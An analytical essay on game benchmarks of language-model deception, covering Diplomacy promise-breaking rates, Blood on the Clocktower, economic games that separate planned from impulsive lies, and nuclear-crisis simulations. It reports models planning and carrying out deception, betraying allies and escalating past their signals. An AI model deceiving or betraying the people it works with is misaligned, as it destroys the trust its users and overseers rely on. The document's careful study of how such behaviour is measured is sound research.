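A model that does well in several games of negotiation and deceit probably has some ability that doesn't depend on one board or harness. The most striking recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a good team tries to identify a secret evil team whose members know each other from the start. Each day the group votes on whom to execute, and each night the leading evil player, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

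*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 such games, which cost Patel about $20,000 to run. Copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. Its rating was about 430 Elo points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it would be expected to win about 92 per cent of games between them.

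A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, and Patel's examples show what good play involved. In one game, GPT-6 Astra, playing the Demon, posed as an investigator and accused its own teammate, at the teammate's suggestion. The good team executed the teammate, found that the accusation was true and trusted the Demon for the rest of the game.

These results can't confirm the Diplomacy ranking, however, because the models Patel discusses are all from 2026 and none is among Duffy and colleagues' twelve. The games also reward different skills. In Patel's tests, a model cooperates until the end with copies of itself that share its goal, whereas in Diplomacy every ally is a rival who may gain by attacking. A model could be excellent at keeping its story consistent with its teammates' and poor at judging when an alliance is no longer worthwhile.

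Similar overall ratings can hide different results by team, as a second ranking for the same party game illustrates. Clocktower Radio has pairs of models play mirrored games and publishes 95 per cent margins. In May 2026 Kimi K2.6 was first with 1747 ± 105 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro second with 1743 ± 101, so their order was close to chance. Kimi K2.6 won 76 per cent of its games on the good team and 74 per cent on the evil one, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88 and 58 per cent. With only 34 and 26 matches, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that anyone studying deception should look at the evil team's results separately.

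Other rankings show clearer leads. In *Agent Island*, Murphy uses a statistical method to estimate each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. GPT-5.5 has an estimated skill of 5.64, compared with 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for the third model. A lead this large makes first place much more meaningful than it is in the Diplomacy table.

The model that wins one game often doesn't win another, though. *The Better Angels of Our Machines* reports a tournament of 17 games in which nine models won titles. A cheap DeepSeek model won six, including go and the social deduction game Mafia, while GPT-5.5 won poker and Gemini 3.1 Pro won chess. GPT-4o-mini, a small and much older model, won an auction game in which the best strategy is not to bid. In the overall ratings, Claude Fable 5 had 1666 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1665, a difference too small to predict who would win the next game.

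Agreement between rankings is more informative when the games are similar and the same models play both. Even then, the rankings may agree because some models reliably follow instructions and answer in the required format. Such models tend to do well in any harness, whether or not they understand alliances. Repeating the Diplomacy games with other opponents and countries would be a better test of whether the ranking reflects skill at negotiation than adding another party game.

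Agreement also doesn't show how well any of the models play. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks models at Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, with GPT-5 first and GPT-OSS last. The organisers chose only models that already played reasonably well, and they warn that last place doesn't make a model bad. Likewise, first place only shows that a model did better than the others ranked. GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking in McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), where models write programs to play the video game StarCraft, but its programs win only 7 per cent of their games against three of the best programs written by people.

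## How betrayal is defined and counted

An accusation of betrayal depends on what a model promised, what it meant and what it then did, whereas a ranking needs only a score. Duffy and colleagues give the most detailed figures for Diplomacy, with "betrayal rates" of 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2 and 35.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both figures measure broken promises, some of which may have been betrayals and others changes of plan or simple mistakes.

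### Four explanations for one missing order

In the Baltic example, England promised that its fleet would support Germany's attack on Prussia. If the attack fails and the game record shows that the English fleet held, at least four explanations would fit that record.

| What happened | Broken promise | Lie | Betrayal | Failure to carry out what England meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England never meant to help. It wanted Germany and Russia to stay locked in a fight while it took Denmark. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
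| England meant to help, but Russia then offered it Norway for staying out, and England accepted. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| England meant to help, but decided that the attack would expose Germany's own centres, and held for Germany's sake. | Yes | No | No | No |
| England meant to help, but wrote the support order incorrectly, and the harness replaced it with a hold. | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A promise-breaking rate counts all four cases, although England betrays Germany in only two of them and lies in only one. When England accepts Russia's offer, it betrays Germany without having lied, because it was sincere when it made the promise. England can also lie without breaking a promise. It might promise support that it doesn't intend to send, then decide that the attack suits it and send the support, which anyone checking only the orders would record as a kept promise.

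The record is the same in all four cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. The text the player wrote before the harness replaced the order reveals a failed order, but the other three cases differ only in what England intended, and when.

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a harness can prompt a model for its private plan every turn and store the answer. But the answer is only text the model produced on request, and it may not match what led to the orders.

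### How Duffy and colleagues count broken promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. They used two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o as model judges, and the procedure went like this:

1. The first judge reads France's messages and marks those that contain a promise. Its instructions cover explicit commitments, offers of the form "If you..., then I..." and looser proposals that begin with "Let's" or "We should".
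2. The same judge gives each promise a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The types are defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support (backing another power's units).
3. Where there are several possible promises, the researchers keep the one with the highest confidence score.
4. The second judge compares the promise with France's next orders and marks it as kept or broken. France can break a promise by attacking, by supporting someone else's attack or by failing to act.

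The models made quite different kinds of promise.

| Share of promises | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 7.9% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 27.8% |
| Neutrality | 48.8% | 41.8% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Offence | 25.6% | 25.2% | 47.9% | 5.4% |
| Support | 17.7% | 18.3% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

They also broke some kinds far more often than others.

| Share of each type that the model broke | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
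|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Offence | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Weighting each model's rates by its shares gives an overall rate of about 44 per cent for Qwen3 and 46 per cent for Mistral-Small, between the two rates the paper reports.

The broad definition of a promise probably raises all these figures. If France writes "Let's attack Austria together" and the other player declines, France has good reason to call off the attack, but the judge can still record a broken promise of offence. The instructions for the second judge have slots for the promises and for the actions that followed, but none for the other player's reply. Conditional offers have the same problem. If France promises support in return for help that never comes, it has no obligation to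 give that support, yet the judge has to answer either "kept" or "broken".

The judge also picks a reason for each broken promise from a short list: the player was under pressure, seized an opportunity, followed a long-term plan or acted chaotically. None of these clearly describes a player who tried to keep the promise but wrote a bad order. The reported rates combine all the reasons.

Checking a promise only against the next orders can also make the count too low. The clearest betrayal that Duffy and colleagues describe came three turns after the promise. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied. France invaded in spring 1908, and wrote in its diary that moving from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion. The procedure would compare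 the 1906 offer with France's orders for autumn 1906, so the invasion would count only if France had renewed its promise shortly before.

Italy had relied on the deal and France gained from breaking it, so this episode is much better evidence of betrayal than a percentage. But the diary passage the researchers quote doesn't mention the agreement. It shows that France attacked deliberately, but not whether the model was ignoring its promise or had lost track of it.

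### How much the mix of promises explains

Kimi-K2 made nearly twice as large a share of offensive promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, and all four models broke most of those. Kimi-K2 might therefore look less reliable only because it made promises of a riskier kind. One can test this by keeping Kimi-K2's rate for each type and giving it Gemini's mix of types:

0.147 × 49.3 + 0.418 × 29.9 + 0.252 × 61.6 + 0.183 × 71.8 = 48.4

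With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would have broken about 48 per cent instead of 51. The same calculation with Gemini's own rates gives 34.2 per cent, slightly below the reported 35.2, perhaps because the researchers averaged over games. The mix therefore accounts for about 3 points of a 17-point gap. Applying Gemini's rates to Kimi-K2's mix gives 39.8 per cent and attributes between 5 and 6 points to the mix, so most of the gap remains under either method.

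Almost all of what remains comes from promises of defence and neutrality. Kimi-K2 and Gemini broke offensive promises about equally often, at 61.6 and 59.8 per cent, but Kimi-K2 broke nearly three times as large a share of its neutrality promises as Gemini did. Technical errors are a poor explanation for that difference, because a garbled order becomes a hold, and a unit that holds usually keeps a neutrality promise. To break one, Kimi-K2 generally had to send a unit where it had said it wouldn't, or support someone else's attack. This is the best evidence in the two tables that the models really played differently, although a model that forgot its promise could give the same orders as one that ignored it.

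The smaller differences may be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues don't report how many promises they checked. If they counted one promise for each turn of orders, eight games lasting to 1925 would give at most 400 per model, and only about 34 of Kimi-K2's would be promises of support. The margin of error on its 71.8 per cent would then be about 15 points, much larger than the 6-point difference from Gemini.

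### What the reliability check tested

To check the judging, the researchers had GPT-4o label 50 messages three times, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Raw agreement was 84 per cent, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5.

The 84 per cent agreement and the κ of 0.5 look far apart because chance agreement was high. If the judge answered yes or no, the two figures imply that it gave the same answer for roughly 80 per cent of the messages. Two judges who labelled messages at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time. κ is 0.5 because 84 per cent is halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement.

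All three "judges" in this check were GPT-4o run at different temperatures, so the check measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy. If GPT-4o mistakes every suggestion for a promise, it will probably do so at all three temperatures, and perfect agreement would not reveal the error. Testing accuracy requires labels from people who know the game, like those the experts supplied for Li and colleagues' study of negotiation tactics. The check also seems to cover only the first half of the procedure, since the researchers describe it as a check on messages. Judging whether a player kept a promise is harder, because the judge must also understand the orders.

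Random errors by the second judge would not create a gap between the models, though. If it gave the wrong verdict in one case out of ten for every model, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to the 16 points that Duffy and colleagues report. Errors could produce the gap only if the judge misread Kimi-K2 more often than Gemini. This could happen, for instance, if Kimi-K2 more often wrote proposals that sounded like firm commitments. If Diplomacy players labeled a few hundred cases, drawn equally from each model's games, their labels would show whether the judge misreads one model more often.

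### Why promises of support fail

The four models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their promises to support another power. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign of strategy, with models keeping promises that barely restrict them, such as staying neutral, and breaking more restrictive ones. The pattern is real, but there is also a more mundane explanation.

A player can keep a neutrality promise by doing nothing. A promise of support requires one particular order, which the harness leaves off its list, and the model may no longer see the promise when it writes its orders. A model could therefore break most of its promises of support without lying. Suppose it means every such promise but remembers only 70 per cent of them, works out the right order for 70 per cent of those, and writes 70 per cent of those orders correctly. It would break about 66 per cent of its promises.

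The overall rate of invalid orders, 6 to 14 per cent, is too low to explain so many broken promises by itself. But that rate covers all orders, including easy ones, and Duffy and colleagues note that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. A model that hardly ever gives support will break most of its promises of support, whether or not they were sincere.

The missing entries in the list can't explain all the broken promises either. The models also broke 60 to 78 per cent of their offensive promises, and joining an attack often takes only an ordinary move, which the harness does list. Passivity may explain some of these broken promises. Mistral-Small, which had the highest rate at 78.1 per cent, gave hold orders more than half the time under the baseline prompts. Proposals that the other player turned down may explain others, and neither cause would make a model treacherous.

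A fairly simple test could separate intention from error. The harness already prompts each model to state, before it writes its orders, whether it intends to keep its agreements. A researcher could take the cases where a model broke a promise of support and count how many of its private summaries included a plan to give that support. If most did, the models failed to carry out their plans. If most included a plan to break the deal, the case for deception would be much stronger. Duffy and colleagues have published data from their games, so others might be able to do this without running new ones.

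The other test is to replay a single turn many times with the usual list of orders, and many times with support for foreign units added to the list. A sharp fall in broken promises with the longer list would show that the harness had caused many of them. The researchers estimate that 120 such replays would cost under $10.

### Recording the plan as well as the promise

Experiments outside Diplomacy have already separated intention from action. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, placed groups of five language-model players in six simple economic games. The work appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and covers three models: GPT-5.2, Claude-Opus-4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In each round, every player goes through three stages:

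1. It writes a private plan, stating what it will do and what it will tell the others.
2. It announces an action publicly, after seeing the announcements of those who spoke before it.
3. It sees all the announcements, along with its own plan, and chooses its real action in private.

After each round, the players see what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. A game lasts ten rounds, and the researchers ran 20 games under each of 126 conditions.

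This design rules out most of the technical errors that could be mistaken for betrayal in the Diplomacy figures. The final prompt repeats the player's announcement, so the player can't lose it between stages. Each choice is either one of two options or a number from 0 to 5, so mistakes like a badly written order are unlikely.

Comparing what a player plans, announces and does gives four patterns. A fully honest player plans, announces and does the same thing. A premeditated deceiver plans to announce one thing and do another, and does so. An impulsive deviator announces its plan honestly and then does something else. A player may also plan to deceive but end up doing what it announced, as when England promises support insincerely and then provides it. This last pattern was fairly common in some games, making up 22 per cent of Claude's rounds in one of them, and a count of broken promises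 would not include any of these cases.

The table covers groups in which all five players were copies of one model. The first number is the percentage of announcements that the players broke. The number in brackets, calculated from the study's breakdown by pattern, is the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude-Opus-4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
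| El Farol Bar: go out, which is fun only if under half the group goes | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: fish in a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must give up a small gain or everyone loses | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods: pay into a pool that the group shares | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
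| Weakest Link: effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (no breaks) | 25.0 (75) |

Across all these groups, about 79 per cent of the broken announcements were premeditated, which is good evidence that language models can plan to mislead others and then follow the plan. But the proportion varies widely. Shi and colleagues single out GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception, where most breaks were unplanned. The same was true of Claude in that game, GPT-5.2 in El Farol and Llama in the Commons. The rate of breaking also varies widely. Claude never broke an announcement in the Weakest Link but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

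The Diner's Dilemma shows why even a planned deception need not be a betrayal. If all five players order the cheap dish, each earns 3 points, and if all order the expensive one, each earns 2. A single player who orders the expensive dish while the rest order the cheap one earns 6.8 and leaves them with 1.8 each. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly every announcement, so a promise-breaking rate doesn't distinguish them. The GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, as a traitor would. The Llama players announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99 points each, close to the best result for the group.

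A falling rate can mislead in a similar way. In the same game, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. The rate fell because Claude had mostly stopped promising to avoid the expensive dish, not because it had become more cooperative. Its average payoff stayed at 2 points, the result when everyone orders that dish.

Results from mixed groups are further evidence that harm and broken promises are separate, because Llama scored lower against the players who deceived less. When one Llama player announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 players, Llama averaged 0.82 points and the others 2.37. With four Claude players, Llama scored 0.02 and the others 2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama trusts announcements that the other models treat as mere talk. That may fit the games with GPT-5.2, whose players had a deception rate of 79 per cent. It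 fits the games with Claude less well, because the Claude players' deception rate was only 14 per cent. The scores imply that the Claude players ordered the expensive dish almost every time, so they must usually have announced it too, yet Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on intention also has a weakness, because the plans are self-reported. The first prompt asks the model what it will do and then, separately, what it will say in public. It also tells the model to maximise its outcome. Asking for the two answers separately may suggest to the model that they could differ.

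*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study that did not ask for such a plan, gives a different impression. Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models a one-off version of the same six games and wrote the announcements themselves, including the one attributed to the tested model. The models departed from that announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. These were broken promises but could hardly be lies, since the model had not chosen what to announce.

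GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures on a five-point scale, from no mention of the announcement to an explicitly strategic argument for breaking it. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that the typical failure looks more like pursuing points without reflection than deliberate deceit. A model might also give less weight to a promise that somebody else wrote for it. Still, the contrast suggests that how deliberate a model appears depends partly on whether the experiment asks it for a plan.

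These studies make it plausible that some of the broken promises in Diplomacy were lies, but they can't show how many. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for other settings. A promise in Diplomacy is also harder to keep and easier to forget than an announcement about dinner.

### Lies and betrayals among human players

Researchers have counted deception among human Diplomacy players in at least two ways, and neither matches the method used for language models. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from 12 games with 84 players and had the players label their own lies. Each game took more than a month. A sender's label is much better evidence of a lie than a judge's guess, because the sender knows what they meant. But it doesn't show whether the sender kept their promises. A player who sincerely promises support and changes their mind an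 hour later has broken a promise but has no lie to label.

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) identified betrayals from players' orders in 249 online games with about 145,000 messages. Two players had an established friendship if they had supported each other's units at least twice in a row over at least three seasons (a season is a spring or autumn turn), with no gap of more than five seasons between friendly acts. A betrayal occurs when such a friendship ends in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer is the player who commits the first. Invading an ally's territory and supporting the ally's enemy both count as hostile. Blocking each other from an empty province doesn't, because allies sometimes arrange this to keep it empty.

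"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal" gives an especially clear example. Germany proposed a joint plan to its long-standing ally Austria. Austria replied "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through" and then immediately invaded German territory. Germany's next message expressed surprise and regret.

Betrayal was common among these players. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35 per cent chance of ending, and pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more had a 23 per cent chance of betrayal. Friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile relationships were to turn friendly.

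The messages also contain some indirect evidence that the betrayers planned ahead. While both players were still acting as friends, the future betrayer wrote more positively than the victim, and the victim used more words about future plans. Niculae and colleagues compared these pairs with similar friendships that lasted, so the length of the alliance alone doesn't explain the difference. But the difference is subtle and could also reflect a friendship that was already weakening.

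Each study counts something different, so comparing these figures with Kimi-K2's 51.2 per cent does not show that language models betray more than people do.

| Study | What the researchers count | Out of | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and colleagues | Promises that the next orders do not honour | Promises that a model judge identified | A model judge |
| Shi and colleagues, *When Agents Lie* | Actions that differ from the announcement | All announcements | Direct comparison |
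| Peskov and colleagues | Lies | All messages | The sender |
| Niculae and colleagues | Friendships that end in hostile acts | Established friendships | A fixed rule for reading orders |

The same behaviour can produce very different betrayal rates, depending on what is counted and what it is divided by. A player might send 100 messages in a game, 20 of which contain a promise, and break eight of those promises, including three they never meant to keep. They also tell two lies about other matters. Counting the three false promises and the two other lies gives five lies per 100 messages, or 5 per cent, while counting broken promises gives eight out of 20, or 40 per cent. If a study of people used the first measure and a study of language models used the second, the models would seem eight times as treacherous, although the behaviour was identical.

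Using Niculae and colleagues' definition for language models would create the opposite problem. Under that definition, two players count as friends only if they support each other's units, which most of the models in Duffy and colleagues' games rarely did. Two models could promise each other peace for ten years, keep the promise and then attack each other without ever having qualified as friends. A count based on this definition might include almost no betrayals in these games, and it would be just as wrong to conclude that the models were more loyal than people.

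A fair comparison would need to count broken promises the same way for language models and people, for example by running Duffy and colleagues' two judges on records of human games. People also change their plans and write wrong orders, so some of their promises would also be counted as broken. Without a human rate measured this way, 51 per cent could be higher than, lower than or about the same as the rate for people.

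## Whether a playing style belongs to the model

A style profile describes what a model is like, so it is more ambitious than a promise-breaking rate, which describes what the model did in one set of games. The best-known profiles come from *AI Diplomacy*. When Every presented the project in June 2025 on Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products, it called OpenAI's o3 "a master manipulator" and reported that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing".

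A newsletter from Every (2025) describes some of the play behind these profiles. As Italy, o3 told Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while secretly planning its downfall. It told different players different stories for more than 40 game years. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany, o3 led a coalition against it, secretly protected it from elimination and then won the game. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game by threatening to burn another player's fleet. The Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat.

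In September 2026 a widely shared chart gave almost the opposite impression of Claude. According to a summary on the news site Digg, Claude models lied and betrayed the most, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was by far the strongest player and didn't need to do either. No account of the chart's method seems to be available, and it is unclear who made it, how many games it covers, which Claude models played, and what counted as a lie or a betrayal. The chart is a good reason to ask whether the 2025 profiles still hold, but very weak evidence about which model lies and betrays the most.

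### From an episode to a trait

Getting from an episode like o3's deception of Germany to a statement about o3 itself takes several steps:

1. The behaviour occurred.
2. It recurs across games.
3. It survives a change of prompt, country and opponents.
4. It holds across versions of a model family. Only claims about "Claude" or "GPT" in general need this step.
5. It therefore belongs to the model and not to the game.
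6. It would also appear if the other players were people.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### What happened, and how often

The evidence that o3 deceived other players is fairly strong. *AI Diplomacy* shows the reasoning behind each move along with the messages, so anyone can compare what o3 told Germany with what it was planning. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can keep up a deception over many turns.

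The claim about Claude Opus 4 is harder to establish because it covers all of the model's games. Every's descriptions also differ in strength. The Product Hunt post describes a refusal to betray anyone, and the newsletter describes "a persistent preference for peace". In the launch article, Every reports only that Claude "often" chose peace over victory. A model that prefers peace may still occasionally betray an ally.

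Even if Claude Opus 4 played 14 games without betraying anyone, that record would be compatible with it committing at least one betrayal in up to 19 per cent of games over the long run. The word "refused" also implies that the model saw a profitable betrayal and turned it down. A model that rarely attacks, or doesn't notice that its ally's centres are unguarded, will also have a clean record. Passages in which Claude weighed up a betrayal and rejected it would be much better evidence of a refusal than the absence of betrayals.

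Every reports "dozens" of games in one place and "countless" in another, and it picked its examples partly because they were exciting. The highlights would look the same even if o3 had been honest and dull in most of its games.

Duffy and colleagues tried to measure one part of style, the tone of a model's messages, more systematically. For each of four models, they ran the messages from 20 games through a small language model trained to classify emotions in text, then averaged the aggression scores for each stage of the game. Qwen3 became more aggressive as the game went on, while Kimi-K2 started high and levelled off in the middle. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small stayed below 0.2 throughout, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1.

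These curves are better evidence of a recurring style than a few memorable episodes are, but an emotion classifier measures aggression in Diplomacy only roughly. "Leave Tyrolia by autumn or I will take Vienna" is a threat without anger, so a model that makes its threats politely could get a low score. "I'm furious at Russia for attacking you, so let's crush them" is angry but friendly to the player who receives it.

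Tone also varied with how the game was going. For every model except Mistral-Small, Duffy and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between aggression and the average relationship between the powers, from about −0.75 to −0.93. (The paper omits the first minus sign but describes the correlation as negative.) Squaring these figures suggests that variation in relations was associated with 56 to 86 per cent of the variation in tone. Qwen3's rising curve may therefore partly reflect games that turned hostile. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because threats can also worsen relations, and two quantities that both drift steadily during a game will correlate even if neither affects the other.

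Kimi-K2's promise-breaking rate varied less from game to game than those of the other three models, which Duffy and colleagues take as a sign of stable behaviour. With eight games per model, luck could account for some of this difference. A model that made fewer promises per game would also look more erratic, because its rate would vary more by chance. For a model that breaks half its promises on average, the standard deviation between games would be about 7 percentage points with 50 promises per game and 16 points with ten.

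The researchers classify Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 as aggressive, Gemini-2.5-Flash as diplomatic and Mistral-Small as unpredictable, but these labels depend on the measure used. Mistral-Small's tone was among the steadiest of the four, and almost half of Qwen3's promises were to stay neutral. The separate measurements are more informative than the labels.

### Other prompts, countries and opponents

The earlier prompt experiments showed that a few lines of instructions can turn a passive model into an attacking one, so no model has a fixed level of aggression. Two models could still differ in the same direction whatever the prompt. Suppose that with a mild prompt, model A breaks 20 per cent of its promises and model B breaks 40 per cent, and that an aggressive prompt raises these figures to 50 and 70. B is then less reliable under both prompts. If the aggressive prompt instead raised A to 70 and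 B to 50, it would make no sense to call either model the more treacherous one without naming the prompt.

Rules can also produce behaviour that looks like character. In the two-player strategy game *Age of LLM*, a rush to launch a nuclear weapon was the dominant pattern, at 78 per cent in the matches with consistent rules. *Age of LLM* attributes this largely to the rules, which have players launch in secret and at the same time, and notes that the prompt encouraged players to seek victory actively. When most models behave alike, the game is a more likely cause than any one model's character.

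The country a model plays also matters. Every's own newsletter mentions R1's "habit of changing personality based on which country it played". R1 may have been role-playing, acting out its idea of Russia or Turkey, or the countries may need different strategies. A threat to burn a fleet in the Black Sea makes sense for a power whose neighbour has a fleet there, but not for England on the first turn. Organisers could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the map and replacing the country names with neutral ones. If R1's manner still changed with its position, role-play would be a poor explanation.

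Duffy and colleagues tested models only as France, so their profiles can't show this effect. But they found that models broke more of their promises to immediate neighbours, who make natural early allies and later rivals. Each country has different neighbours, so moving a model from France to another country could change its promise-breaking rate even if it still treated neighbours the same way.

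Kimi-K2 is the best example of a style that may depend on the opponents. It bullied and then invaded a weak Italy, but gave up Constantinople to o3 without a fight. Duffy and colleagues describe Kimi-K2 as dominating weaker opponents and becoming "markedly restrained against stronger models". They suggest that it was modelling its opponents in a sophisticated way.

That is a possible reading, but the two games differ in more than the opponent's strength. Kimi-K2 held different countries, in different positions, and o3 eliminated it by the end of 1905, so it had only a few turns to judge o3's strength. It may simply have believed what o3 told it. Giving up a centre it could have defended looks more like a mistake than restraint. A test of the explanation would have Kimi-K2 play the same country from the same position many times, half the games against a weak model and half against a strong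 one.

If Kimi-K2 really does bully the weak and give way to the strong, that could itself be its style, because a model can follow a stable rule and still behave very differently with different partners. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who also worked on the Diplomacy harness, studied such rules in a repeated game where two players each choose to cooperate or betray. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*, they summarised each model by how likely it was to cooperate after each of the four possible results of the previous round, and called this its "strategic fingerprint".

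Here is a fingerprint with invented numbers:

| Previous round | Chance that the model cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both players cooperated | 95% |
| The other player betrayed the model | 20% |
| Both betrayed | 30% |
| The model betrayed the other player | 40% |

Against a partner that always cooperates, only the first and last rows matter. If p is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates in the long run, then

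p = 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.89. Against a partner that always betrays, the two middle rows apply, and the same calculation gives 0.27. An observer of the first pairing would describe a loyal partner and an observer of the second would describe a hostile one, although the model followed the same rule in both. A single label from a tournament can't capture this. A useful profile would have to describe how the model responds to different treatment.

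### One model or a whole family

The Product Hunt post's claim is about Claude Opus 4, while the newsletter's is about "the Claude models". Three of the 18 models in the project were Claudes: 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A claim about one may not hold for the others, because a developer trains each model separately and training can change a model's habits. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, for example, a small reward for messages eventually made a Qwen3 model send duplicates.

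Duffy and colleagues report that as models gained supply centres, they increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, with Claude Opus 4 as the only exception. This fits the peaceful profile, but it also counts somewhat against a profile shared by the whole Claude family. The researchers also evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and if the comparison includes them, they followed the general pattern.

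However, the paper is inconsistent about whose ratings this comparison measures. According to the graph's caption, they are the growing power's ratings of the others, which would mean that Claude Opus 4 went on seeing its rivals as friends. The main text cites the same graph for the others' ratings of the growing power, which would mean that the rivals went on seeing Claude Opus 4 as a friend, perhaps because it was loyal or because it was good at appearing so.

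Friendly ratings also don't guarantee loyal behaviour. A model can rate a neighbour as friendly and attack it on the next turn because the neighbour's centres are the easiest to take. If Claude Opus 4 seldom held many centres, there would be little data on how it behaved when it did.

### Does the style carry over to another game?

If a style belongs to a model, it should show up in games with different rules. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) offers a partial test. It simulates a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers over, for instance, scarce resources or disputed territory. Each turn, both sides publicly signal what they intend to do and then choose an action, which may differ from the signal. The models also remember earlier shocks. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played 21 games and produced about 760,000 words of reasoning.

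In scenarios without a deadline, Claude almost always did what it had signalled while the stakes were low. When the conflict escalated, it went further than it had signalled, and its opponents were slow to notice. GPT-5.2 usually kept to its signals and avoided escalation, which its opponents exploited. With a deadline, it launched sudden and massive nuclear attacks. Gemini was deliberately erratic, which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy of making opponents fear unpredictable behaviour.

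*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the paper on these games, reports that Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on this measure, though Payne describes them very differently. An average can hide such a difference. A model whose actions match its signals on 95 per cent of turns in the calmer two-thirds of a game, and on 30 per cent of turns in the rest, averages 73 per cent, the same as a model that stays at 73 per cent throughout.

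Outcomes can also mislead about what a model chose. In one game GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the final turn, and a rule that simulates accidents turned it into the all-out nuclear war that ended the game. Some of the behaviour the models shared may also come from the simulation. None of the three ever used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

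Payne sees a resemblance between these styles and those in the earlier study of cooperation and betrayal, where GPT was trusting, Claude was "savvy and flexible" and Gemini was ruthless. The resemblance is clearest for Gemini. GPT's trusting style carried over only to the scenarios without a deadline. Claude is the hardest to judge because "savvy and flexible" could describe almost any behavior. It fits both the 2025 study, where Anthropic's model was the most forgiving after a betrayal, and the nuclear crises, where Claude built up trust in order to exploit it.

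In a stricter test, researchers would fix the profiles in advance, and someone who didn't know which model played which side would match them to the new games. Even that would show little with three models, because someone guessing at random would match all three correctly one time in six. The two studies also used different models, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only after the first study, so a change in style could come from the new game or the new model.

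Neither game quite tests betrayal as it occurs in Diplomacy, where a player breaks an agreement with a partner. A player who misleads a declared enemy in a nuclear crisis lies but breaks no such agreement. A model could be willing to deceive its enemies and still be loyal to its allies, as many people are.

The bluffing game Coup raises the same issue, and it helps that one of the players was the May 2025 version of Claude Opus 4. In Coup, players hold hidden cards and may falsely claim to have a useful one, but others can challenge the claim. Saba Imran had six models play repeated games, with no extra incentive for winning, and all of them, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes deceived their opponents. But a false claim about a card breaks no promise, so this doesn't contradict the report that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray its allies in Diplomacy.

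None of these games involved people. *AI Diplomacy*, the project behind the 2025 profiles, had not yet run any that did when a Product Hunt user asked how the models would do against a human player. A team member replied that they would try to launch that next. If a model's style depends on its opponents, finding out how it treats people requires games with people.

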